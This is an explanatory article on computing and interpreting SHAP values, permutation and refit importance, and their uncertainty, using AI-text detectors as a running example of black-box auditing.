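# Explaining classifiers from the outside: SHAP values, feature importance and their uncertainty

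## Explaining a classifier from its inputs and outputs

Feature attribution methods work out which inputs a classifier's output depends on, and by how much. A classifier is a program that uses a description of a case to assign it to a class: an email to "phishing" or "legitimate", a card payment to "fraud" or "normal", an essay to "human-written" or "AI-written". Developers usually fit the classifier's rule to examples whose class, or label, they already know, and the fitted rule may combine hundreds of inputs in a way that nobody can understand by reading it. Attribution methods such as SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) assign a number to each input. Many of them only require running the classifier and looking at its outputs.

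### Detectors, scores and thresholds

AI-text detectors are a convenient example because some of them use a short list of measurements that a reader could check by hand. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, built one from 14 such measurements. Each is a feature, meaning a property of the case expressed as a number. Word variety (called lexical diversity in the paper) is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Mean sentence length is the number of words divided by the number of sentences. A text of 300 words in 15 sentences, with 180 different words, has a word variety of 0.60 and a mean sentence length of 20. Entropy, another of the 14, is high when a text uses its different words about equally often and low when a few words make up most of the text.

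Their detector is a logistic regression. It puts the features on a common scale, multiplies each by a fitted weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{14} x_{14}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The $x$'s are the features and the $\beta$'s are the weights. A detector is a classifier that gives each case a score and flags the case when the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. With the same scores throughout, the detector caught 80.1% of AI-generated texts when the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones, 91.3% when it wrongly flagged 5%, and 94.8% when it wrongly flagged 10%.

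A detector's scores can rank texts well even when its flags are unreliable. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 284 features and tested them on kinds of text and families of language model that were both absent from training. The detectors averaged 0.951 on a measure of how well the scores rank AI texts above human ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They averaged only 0.602 on macro F1, which evaluates the flags at the detector's own threshold. El Attar and colleagues explain that scores can shift relative to the threshold when the data change. Explaining a score therefore doesn't necessarily explain a flag, since a feature may raise a text's score from 0.90 to 0.97 without changing whether the detector flags it.

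The meaning of the score also differs between products. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, averaged the probabilities from four classifiers and flagged a text at 0.5. Turnitin, a company whose detector many universities use, reports the share of a document that its model attributes to AI, which is not a probability. According to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?*, the report shows an asterisk instead of a number for scores from 1% to 19%. The company had tested the detector on 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT's release and found false positives more common at scores below 20%.

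### Query access

A person who can submit inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see weights, code or internal calculations, has query access, which auditing researchers also call black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. Whatever the auditor finds is behaviour of the system itself, and the same test still runs after the developer swaps in a new model. Cen and Alur also note that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

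Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe in more detail what black-box access leaves out. It excludes the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values in a network) and its gradients (how fast the output changes with each input). It also excludes material around the model, such as training data, code and documentation. Cen and Alur also think that query access is sometimes not enough, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

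Two practical problems make attribution harder for an outsider. First, the classifier's output may be coarse. Turnitin shows an asterisk for both 5% and 15%, so an outsider who edits an essay cannot see the score move from one to the other. Second, the input is usually a text, not a list of features. To raise the mean sentence length, the outsider has to join sentences, which may also change the word count and word variety. Someone who can enter the features directly can change one and hold the rest fixed, but the resulting combination may be one that no real text has.

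### One case, many cases and a ranking

An attribution is a number assigned to one feature for one prediction. A SHAP value is an attribution that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. In Pudasaini and colleagues' plots for individual texts, for example, the number of paragraphs contributed between 0.091 and 0.250 to the output. Attributions can be positive or negative, so the same feature can push one essay towards a flag and another away from it.

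Global importance is one number per feature that summarises its role over many cases. With SHAP, this is usually the average size of the feature's attributions, ignoring sign. For example, if word variety has attributions of +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 in four invented texts, the plain average is zero, which would suggest that the feature does nothing, while the average size is 0.2. The average size is more useful, but it doesn't show the direction of the effect and matches none of the four texts. A student who wants to know why a detector flagged one essay needs the attributions for that essay.

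A ranking loses more information because it leaves out the size of the gaps between features. Shan and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature's values in the training data and retrained the detector. For texts by Qwen-2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for entropy, 12 for word count, 7 for burstiness (how unevenly a text repeats its words), 7 for word variety and 6 for lexical density (the proportion of content words). In a ranking, the ten-point gap at the top and the one-point gap at the bottom each count as one place. A small change in the results could reorder the last three features, but it would take a much larger one to move entropy out of first place.

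Shan and colleagues call their measure permutation importance, but that term normally means the rise in error when one shuffles a feature's values without retraining the model. Because they retrain, their measure is closer to refit importance, the rise in error when one retrains the model without the feature.

### Correlated features

Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. The correlation coefficient, $r$, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Text features are almost certain to correlate because of how they are defined. For example, longer texts repeat more of their words, so word variety tends to drop as word count grows. Entropy and burstiness are both calculated from the same table of word counts.

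Researchers usually remove the most heavily overlapping features before training. Shan and colleagues cut 26 candidate features to 14, partly by excluding pairs with a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9. El Attar and colleagues kept only one measure from each set of theoretically equivalent ones, including several versions of word variety. This helps, but a cut-off of 0.9 still allows a pair correlated at 0.8. A model can get much the same information from either feature in such a pair, so which one is rated more important may be almost a matter of chance during training.

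### Three questions behind one ranking

Suppose that an analysis puts word variety first. A reader might conclude that this detector's scores depend heavily on word variety, that a detector trained without it would do worse, or that AI-written and human-written texts really differ in word variety. These are separate claims. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate them by asking what it would take for a feature to be irrelevant:

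- For the model in hand, a feature is irrelevant if changing it, with the others fixed, never changes the output.
- For retraining, it is irrelevant if the best model without it makes no more error than the best model with it.
- For the world, it is irrelevant if it carries no information about the label.

Duplicated features show how much the answers can differ. In an example adapted from Raskutti and colleagues, a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, and the label equals that measurement. Model A outputs $x_2$, and Model B outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. Both always output the correct label, so their outputs are identical in every case that could occur.

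| Question about $x_1$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on it? | No | Yes |
| Would error rise after retraining without it? | No | No |
| Is it related to the label? | Yes | Yes |

Only a query with $x_1 \neq x_2$ would distinguish the two models, and no real case has $x_1 \neq x_2$. This is a problem if the explanation should stay close to realistic data.

Conversely, a model can depend on a feature that has no relation to the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with such a feature, $x_1$, an exact copy of it, $x_2$, and the model $x_1 - x_2$. The model's output is always zero on the original data, but shuffling $x_1$ among the cases raises the average squared error from 1 to 3.

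"Related to the label" can mean related on its own or related once the other features are known. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two coin flips and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them comes up heads. Neither flip alone helps in guessing the label, but together they determine it. A doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, or whether the test for it is still worth running when the other results are in. A biomarker can be associated with the disease but add no information once those results are known.

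At least some of this shows up in ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues trained one standard model on 731 days of bicycle rentals and compared permutation importance with refit importance. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six by both measures, but in a different order. In Shan and colleagues' detector, several features had fairly large weights, yet scrambling them before retraining reduced accuracy only a little. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), a replication study, however, SHAP values broadly agreed with the effect of removing whole groups of features and retraining.

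Whether AI-generated text has more varied words than human writing depends on which texts are compared. Shan and colleagues found word variety two standard deviations higher in AI-generated text (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists the opposite, more frequent reuse of the same words, as a known sign of AI. Pudasaini and colleagues found that the direction differed between benchmarks. Average word variety was 0.590 for AI and 0.555 for humans in one benchmark, 0.608 and 0.626 in another, and 0.494 for both in a third. A detector trained on the first benchmark could learn to treat higher word variety as a sign of AI, which would be accurate there but wrong for the second.

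*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argued that the right way to compute SHAP values depends on whether an analyst wants them to be true to the model or to the data. Different questions also require different kinds of access. An outsider can, in principle, find out what a model's output depends on by querying it. Questions that involve retraining the model require the training data and the training procedure, which an outsider rarely has. Questions about relations in the world require labelled cases, but do not strictly require the classifier.

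### Standard errors, confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Importance figures are calculated from a sample, so a different sample would give different figures. Suppose an auditor rewrites 100 texts to have longer sentences and records the change in the detector's score for each. The average change is +0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the change varies widely from text to text.

The standard error is how much the average would typically vary from one sample of 100 texts to the next. For independent cases, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here $0.20/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Here it extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, from 0.00 to 0.08. The auditor's data are therefore compatible with almost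 no effect and with an effect twice the estimate. With 400 texts and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.01 and the interval 0.02 to 0.06.

The bootstrap produces a similar range by repeated resampling. The auditor draws 100 changes at random from the list of 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some texts turn up two or three times and others not at all. The auditor averages the draw and repeats the process, say, 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the 2,000 averages estimates the standard error, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them serves as a confidence interval. The same procedure can be run on quantities with no convenient formula, such as a feature's place in a ranking, though the results there may not be reliable.

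A plus-or-minus sign can stand for any of these quantities. Shan and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.74% ± 0.61, where 0.61 is the standard deviation over ten training runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of their average would be about 0.19. But the runs all draw on the same collection of texts, so neither number reflects how much the accuracy could change with a newly gathered collection. The auditor's interval applies only to one fixed detector, which the vendor may retrain next month.

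### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can evaluate attributions using mathematical arguments, artificial data and working detectors. A theorem establishes what must hold for every model that meets its assumptions, and a single counterexample can disprove an inference such as "high importance, therefore related to the label". Neither shows how often the problem occurs in practice. Researchers can measure that on artificial data, where they chose the informative features and so know the right answer, but the results apply to real data only to the extent that the two are similar. Studies of working detectors are more realistic, but the right answer is unknown. An attribution study can still reveal that a detector depends on paragraph breaks, though it cannot establish that a feature ranking is correct.

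Rerunning an explanation on the same data or on smaller samples measures how stable it is. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a stable explanation can still be unreliable, because it may measure the wrong notion of relevance. Statistical methods can turn the variation between runs into a confidence interval once the analyst has decided whether the interval is about the model, its retraining or the world.

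## How SHAP values and permutation importance are computed

SHAP applies an idea from game theory to classifiers. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. For example, a guitarist may add little alone but a lot to a band that already has a drummer and a singer. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. In SHAP the members are features and the earnings are the classifier's output.

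### The Shapley formula

Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. This rule is the value function. With $d$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the full set of features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The square bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the subset. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, $i$ comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the other two features is its only predecessor in a sixth.

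Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, list the four properties behind the formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the output with every feature known minus the output with none known.
- Symmetry: two features have equal values if they add the same amount to every subset that contains neither.
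- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two value functions, the Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the two sets of values.

Shapley proved that no other division has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and derived the same formula from slightly different conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset.

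Some common importance measures fail this condition. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two decision trees for a disease-risk score. The first gives 80 points to a patient with both fever and cough and none to anyone else. The second is the same but adds 10 points for a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the SHAP value of the cough rises from 30 in the first tree to 35 in the second. Tree software often reports the number of splits on a feature and the total reduction in training error from those splits, and both measures are lower for the cough in the second tree. The paper also describes a study in which 34 people were shown the first tree. The patient's score was 60 points above the average of 20, and participants were asked to divide those 60 points between fever and cough. The most popular answer was an even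 split, which matches the SHAP values. This mildly supports the symmetry property, though few people would dispute an even split in this case.

These properties concern the value function $v$, not the classifier itself. The uniqueness proof applies only once $v$ has been chosen, and it doesn't show how to choose it.

### Filling in absent features

A band can play without its drummer, but most classifiers cannot run with half of their inputs missing. SHAP gets around this with a background sample, a set of cases that supply stand-in values. To find $v(S)$ for a text, the analyst keeps the text's own values for the features in $S$, copies the remaining values from a background case, and runs the detector on the mixture. The analyst repeats this for all $K$ background cases and averages the outputs:

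$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{-S}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $x_S$ contains the known features of the text, and $b^{(k)}_{-S}$ contains the absent features, taken from background case $k$. This is the marginal value function, which fills in the absent features from the background regardless of the values of the known ones.

Suppose a detector uses three yes-or-no features and has the score

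$$f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB$$

The detector takes C as an input but does not use it. The text has A = B = C = 1, so its score is 0.80. In the background sample, each feature equals 1 in half of the cases, and A and B are independent. If no feature is known, the average score is $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.35$. The average is 0.55 if only A is known, 0.50 if only B is known and 0.80 if both are known, and also knowing C does not change any of these averages.

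A adds $0.55 - 0.35 = 0.20$ in the three orders where it comes before B and $0.80 - 0.50 = 0.30$ in the other three, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. B adds 0.15 if it comes before A and 0.25 if it comes after, so its value is 0.20. C has a value of zero. The three values sum to 0.45, the difference between the text's score of 0.80 and the background average of 0.35.

Linearity gives the same result. The term $0.2A$ contributes $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.10$ to A, and $0.1B$ contributes 0.05 to B. The product term is 0.40 for this text and 0.10 on average, and by symmetry each feature gets half of the 0.30 difference, or 0.15. For a detector with no product terms, every SHAP value is the feature's weight times its difference from the background average. This applies to logistic regressions such as Shan and colleagues' 14-feature detector, as long as the analyst explains the weighted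 total rather than the score computed from it.

SHAP values depend on the background sample because they measure each feature's contribution relative to it. With a single reference text where A = B = 0, A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.30. If every background text has A = 1, A gets zero, even though removing A would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.20. The SHAP package's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a few typical cases for larger ones. An outsider without the training set has to collect their own background sample.

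SHAP values also depend on the form of the detector's output. SHAP can convert probabilities to log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, before calculating the differences, which gives A 1.10 and B 0.90. If the outsider sees only whether the score passes 0.5, the output is 1 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, so A and B each get 0.375.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

Now suppose C equals A in every background case and everything else stays the same. The marginal values remain 0.25, 0.20 and 0, because the detector still does not use C. The conditional value function gives a different result because it defines $v(S)$ as the average output over cases that share the known values, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. If C = 1 is known, only cases with A = 1 remain, so the expected score rises from 0.35 to 0.55.

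| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the conditional function, B adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.25 in any other position, which averages to 0.217. A adds 0.20 if it comes first, 0.30 if it comes straight after B, and nothing once C is known. Its average is 0.117, and by symmetry so is C's. The total is still 0.45, but B now ranks above A, and C gets as much credit as A even though the detector never uses it.

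Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function. Because conditional averages are hard to calculate, they approximated them by assuming that the features were independent, which turns the conditional formula into the marginal one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal formula is the right definition and that trying to approximate the conditional one more closely is a mistake.

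Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of the real object from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the real features. To measure the effect of entering A = 1, one changes that number and lets the other inputs vary as they usually do, because entering A = 1 doesn't change the number entered for C. Conditional filling lets the other inputs change along with A, so it mixes their effects into A's. In their two-feature example, the model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. When both are 1, the conditional method gives each of them 0.25.

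The main objection to marginal filling is that it runs the model on impossible cases. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* attributes this objection to Frye and colleagues. When C is known and A is not, half of the mixtures in the example have C = 1 and A = 0, a combination that no background text has. This is harmless here because the detector does not use C. But suppose it also added 0.4 whenever A = 1 and C = 0. No real text's score would change, but A's marginal value would rise to 0.35 and C's would fall to −0.10. The conditional values would stay the same. Training does little to constrain a model's output on inputs that never occur, so some of the credit could reflect behaviour that affects nobody.

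A defender of marginal filling can reply that the detector does contain this rule, and that someone trying to fool it might write the first text with A but not C. Someone auditing the detector for weaknesses would want to know about the rule, but someone explaining a flag to a student probably wouldn't.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tested the marginal and conditional functions on two tasks, one suited to each. The first task used a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, the test ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to their average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. The second task used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which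 tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

Neither result shows which definition is better in general. In a model that adds up weighted features, setting one feature to its average changes the total by exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value, so the loan test was bound to favour the marginal ranking. The same applies to an experiment by Janzing and colleagues, who took weight times distance from the average as the correct answer for linear models. The gene test favours methods that spread credit over correlated features, as conditional values do. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* got a similar improvement by keeping marginal values and switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation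 took six hours on a laptop.

Conditional values are hard to estimate in practice when there are many continuous features. With three yes-or-no features, an analyst can count the background cases that match, but with 14 continuous features, almost no background text will match on even three of them. The analyst then has to model how the features vary together, and errors in that model carry over into the attributions.

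Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to four features from a US health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When the explanation included body mass index anyway, that feature received credit and the others received relatively less. In the A, B, C example, A's conditional value is 0.25 if the list contains only A and B, and 0.117 if it also contains C. Listing a feature the model doesn't use can help find proxies, since a detector with no direct information about a writer's first language may still depend on it through correlated features. The paper notes that a simple check of correlations could also reveal this.

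*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third value function for analysts who know, or are willing to assume, what causes what. It gives the output that would result if someone set the known features to their values in the world and other features changed in response. Marginal values leave out these indirect effects. In the example, if C causes A, setting C to 1 also makes A equal 1, and the result is the same as the conditional one. If A causes C, or something else causes both, setting C to 1 leaves A unchanged, and C gets zero. The causal assumptions may be hard to defend for text features. For example, word variety depends partly on length, but a writer can also change it without changing the length.

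Whitehouse and colleagues report that the marginal function now dominates in recent papers and the most widely used software, and that the creators of SHAP later came to favour it. The marginal function suits an audit of one detector because it always assigns zero to a feature that has no effect on the output. An analyst studying how AI-written text differs from human writing has more reason to use conditional values, though studying the texts directly may be simpler.

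### Estimating SHAP values from queries

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires $v(S)$ for every subset of the features. Three features have 8 subsets, Shan and colleagues' 14 features have 16,384, and El Attar and colleagues' 284 have more than $10^{85}$. Computing each $v(S)$ takes one run of the detector per background case. By default, *kernelshap*, a package for the statistical language R, calculates exact values for up to eight features and uses 200 background cases. With eight features, that comes to about 51,000 runs for each text explained. With more features, software has to estimate the values.

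KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. Each subset becomes one data point. The inputs are $d$ indicators $z_1, \dots, z_d$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is known and 0 if not, and the target is $v(S)$. KernelSHAP then looks for the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

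over all subsets except the empty and the full one, on condition that the $\phi_i$ sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The weights $\pi(S)$ favour very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to isolate. With 14 features, a subset of one gets 924 times the weight of a subset of seven.

With these weights, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the original A, B, C example, the six intermediate subsets all have the same weight, and the regression returns 0.25, 0.20 and 0. These are the correct Shapley values even though a sum of separate effects poorly describes a detector with a product term. For example, the regression predicts $0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60$ when only A is known, but the true figure is 0.55.

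In practice KernelSHAP evaluates a random selection of subsets, and it needs only the detector's outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that it uses the marginal value function by default and so inherits that function's problems with correlated features. Two runs that draw different subsets will give slightly different values. Covert and Lee (2020) proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the variance of a slightly modified version is inversely proportional to the number of subsets sampled, so four times as many subsets halve the typical error. In 250 repeated runs on one prediction from census data, the original version had almost no bias and a lower variance than the modified one.

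Covert and Lee also proposed sampling in pairs: whenever the program draws a subset, it evaluates the complement too, meaning all the features left out of the subset. This worked well in practice, but a general explanation came only with Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. The reason becomes visible when one rearranges Shapley's formula so that every subset containing feature $i$ stands next to its complement:

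$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big]$$

For A in the example, using the marginal column of the table, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.55-0.50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.80-0.35) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.55-0.50) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.80-0.35) = 0.25$$

Shapley values depend only on the differences between each subset's value and its complement's. Paired sampling draws the two together, which removes whatever their values have in common from the regression before it can add noise. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the paired regression still has the exact Shapley values as its solution. Pairing isn't guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independent draws, but it helped on every dataset where Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with unpaired sampling.

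Permutation sampling is closer to Shapley's original idea. The program draws a random order of the features and changes them one at a time. ModelOriented, which publishes R packages for explaining models, describes a version that starts with all the features known, removes them one by one, and then restores them in the same order. With the order A, B, C, the expected score in the example goes from 0.80 to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.35, then back up to 0.55, 0.80 and 0.80. A's two changes are 0.30 and 0.20, B's are 0.15 and 0.25, and C's are both zero. The averages, 0.25, 0.20 and 0, are the exact SHAP values, found after seven evaluations of $v$. One pass gives exact values whenever no more than two features interact at a time. With more complicated interactions, the program has to average over many orders.

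Computing SHAP values can still be expensive for an outsider. By default, the KernelSHAP routine in the SHAP package evaluates 2,048 subsets plus two more per feature, or 2,076 for a detector with 14 features. With 100 background texts, explaining one text takes 207,600 runs of the detector. If the vendor charged one cent per query, that explanation would cost about $2,000, and a global importance based on 500 texts would cost about $1 million. Using a single reference text would reduce the cost of one explanation to $21, but it would also change what the SHAP values mean, as in the example above.

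Since version 0.47.0, the same routine also defaults to keeping only the ten features that look most important and giving the rest a value of zero. In an explanation of a 14-feature detector, at least four zeros would then come from this default, so they wouldn't be evidence that the detector ignores those features.

Newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of queries. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a simple model to the sampled values of $v$, calculate that model's Shapley values exactly, and then correct those Shapley values using the model's remaining errors. When the simple model is a set of decision trees, the error can be up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. With very few queries, the tree version does worse than KernelSHAP because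 the trees have too little data to learn from. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions between features to KernelSHAP's regression and also improves on both older methods. OddSHAP, introduced by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only the interactions that can affect the result after pairing.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on eight classifiers and datasets. One was a language model that predicts whether a film review is positive, applied to excerpts of 14 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because 14 tokens have only 16,384 subsets, they could calculate the exact values and check the estimates against them. Each method was limited to 1,440 subsets. The table gives the typical error on the film reviews, in units of the classifier's output, and the average rank over all eight tests. LeverageSHAP is a variant of KernelSHAP that samples every subset size equally often.

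| Estimator | Typical error on the text classifier | Average rank, eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.009 | 3.25 |
| Witter and colleagues' method | 0.006 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.007 | 1.50 |

An error of 0.025 could easily swap two features whose values are 0.03 and 0.04, while an error of 0.006 probably would not. All the methods had about 100 subsets per token, and at that rate an essay of 400 tokens would need 40,000. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives some theoretical support for scaling up in this way. The number of sampled subsets that KernelSHAP needs before its error settles into a predictable pattern grows roughly in line with the number of features $n$, as $n \log^4 n$. For LeverageSHAP, it grows as $n \log^2 n$. The total number of possible subsets grows much faster,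 doubling with every added feature.

### Attributions for pieces of text

Someone who can submit only whole texts can treat the tokens as features. To make a token absent, the program deletes it or replaces it with a neutral placeholder, then queries the detector again. The resulting SHAP values show which passages raised the score. They don't directly show whether the detector uses word variety, since deleting a word changes other features too. A text with half its words missing is also unlike anything people submit, so the objection about impossible cases is especially strong here.

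Grouping tokens reduces both the number of queries and the damage to the text. The SHAP package's partition method arranges tokens in a hierarchy, such as words within phrases within sentences. It first divides the credit among the largest groups, then divides each group's share among the smaller groups inside it. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values in which the members of a group always join together. If the queries run out before reaching single words, the credit stays with a phrase or a sentence. SHAP's *Partition explainer* recommends this for text, where it makes sense to credit a continuous passage, but not for tables of features.

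Grouping also makes the choice of value function matter less. If A and C form one group in the example where they are always equal, the group adds 0.20 when it comes before B and 0.30 when it comes after, so it gets 0.25 and B gets 0.20. These totals are the same with marginal and conditional filling, and B no longer ranks above A. The two methods differ only in how they split the 0.25 between A and C. For a detector with several overlapping measures of vocabulary, one figure for the whole group may be all that an analyst can defend.

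### TreeSHAP

Many detectors are collections of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests such as "is word variety above 0.6?" until it reaches an output. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, which calculates exact SHAP values for such models without sampling subsets of features. It goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of all subsets that would end up in each branch. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ end points each, a maximum depth of $D$, and $M$ features, this reduces the computation from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. TreeSHAP computed the SHAP values for a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

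TreeSHAP has to read the trees to compute SHAP values. It uses the feature and threshold at each split, the output at each leaf and, in the original version, the number of training cases that went down each branch. The documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, therefore labels it "whitebox". A study that reports TreeSHAP values relied on access to the model's internals, even if the paper calls SHAP model-agnostic. TreeSHAP's speed and precision therefore don't show what an outsider could achieve by querying the model.

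The SHAP package offers two versions of TreeSHAP. In one, the analyst supplies a background sample and gets marginal SHAP values, which an outsider with the same sample could estimate by querying the detector. The other needs no background sample because, according to the SHAP documentation, the model file already records how many training cases followed each path. Those counts are used to roughly approximate conditional averages, and an outsider cannot get them through queries. Two papers that both report using TreeSHAP may therefore have used different value functions.

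### Permutation importance and refit importance

Mean absolute SHAP summarises explanations of single predictions. Permutation importance is global from the start, and it measures error instead of output. The analyst takes a set of labelled cases that the model hasn't seen in training and calculates the detector's average error. Next, the analyst shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, leaves everything else in place, runs the detector again and calculates the new error. The rise is the feature's permutation importance. Because a single shuffle may be lucky or unlucky, it is common to average over several. In symbols,

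$$\text{PI}_j = E\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where $Y$ is the label, $L$ measures the error, $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. The procedure requires labels and query access but no internals. With 1,000 texts, 14 features and ten shuffles each, it takes 141,000 runs of the detector, fewer than the default KernelSHAP routine above needs for a single text.

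Shuffling a feature creates impossible combinations of values, just as marginal filling does. Ewald and colleagues describe a conditional version that shuffles a feature while preserving its relation to the others, for example by swapping word variety values only between texts of similar length. As with conditional SHAP values, the analyst has to model that relation before computing the importance.

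To compute refit importance, the analyst retrains the model without the feature, using the same procedure, and measures how much the error on held-out cases increases. For 14 features, this means training 15 models, or more if the procedure is random enough to need repeats. This method creates no impossible cases, but it describes the training procedure more than any particular detector.

The example shows how far the measures can differ. In this example, C still equals A, all four combinations of A and B are equally common, and the detector is perfectly calibrated, so exactly 80% of texts with a score of 0.80 are AI-written. Error is the squared difference between the score and the label, which is 1 for AI-written texts and 0 for human-written ones.

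| Global importance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Refit importance | 0 | 0.0325 | 0 |

A's marginal SHAP value is ±0.25 in texts with B and ±0.15 in texts without it, so its average size is 0.20. For permutation importance, a shuffle changes the value of A in half of the texts. The score then moves by 0.6 if B is present and by 0.2 if it isn't. The squares of these changes are 0.36 and 0.04, and half their average is 0.10. Refit importance is zero for A because a retrained detector can use C instead. A retrained detector can't replace B, so B comes first. The rows are in different units, so only the order within each row is comparable. A comes first in two rows and B in the other two, even though the calculation involves no sampling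 error.

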